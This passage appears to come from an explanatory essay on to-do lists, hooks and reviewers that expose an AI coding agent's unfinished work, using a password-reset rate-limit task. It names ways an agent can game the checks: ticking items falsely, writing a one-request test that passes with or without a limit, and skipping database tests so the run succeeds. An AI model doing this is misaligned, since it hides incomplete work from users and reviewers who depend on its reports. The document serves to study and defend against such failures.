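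When it tries to finish, two items about the reset endpoint are still open. The most likely result is that the agent sees them and does the work, so there is nothing left to disclose. If it ticks them by mistake, the reviewer sends repeated reset requests, none of them is refused, and both items reopen. The hook rejects the tick for the full test run. If the agent still can't repair the reset endpoint, its report might read:

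```
Not finished
  Blocked  full test run: no database. Which one should I use?
  Open     limit password resets: 50 requests sent, none refused
  Open     test the reset limit: no such test found
Finished
  Done     limit login: sixth attempt refused
  Done     test the login limit: 4 tests passed
  Done     update docs: file changed, content not checked
```

All three pieces of skipped work are now visible, and so is the weak evidence for the documentation. Any of these could still go unnoticed if something else went wrong.

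| Skipped work | How it could still escape |
|---|---|
| Limit on the reset endpoint | The model that writes the list reads the request as being about login only, and the reviewer makes the same mistake |
| Tests for the reset limit | The agent writes a test that sends a single reset request, which passes with or without a limit |
| Full test run | The agent sets the tests that need a database to be skipped, so the command succeeds |

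The first of these is the least likely, because two models would have to miss words in the request. The weak test is more worrying because it satisfies the item, the hook and the count in the final report. Only a reviewer that reads the test or tries the endpoint would find the fault.

A to-do list built from the user's request leaves out requirements the user never stated. If the limit counts attempts from each internet address, an attacker with a thousand addresses gets a thousand times as many guesses. The user would certainly want to know this, but the list has no item for it because the request doesn't mention it. As the Qwen Team points out in *The Verification Horizon*, people often can't say everything they expect until they see a counterexample.
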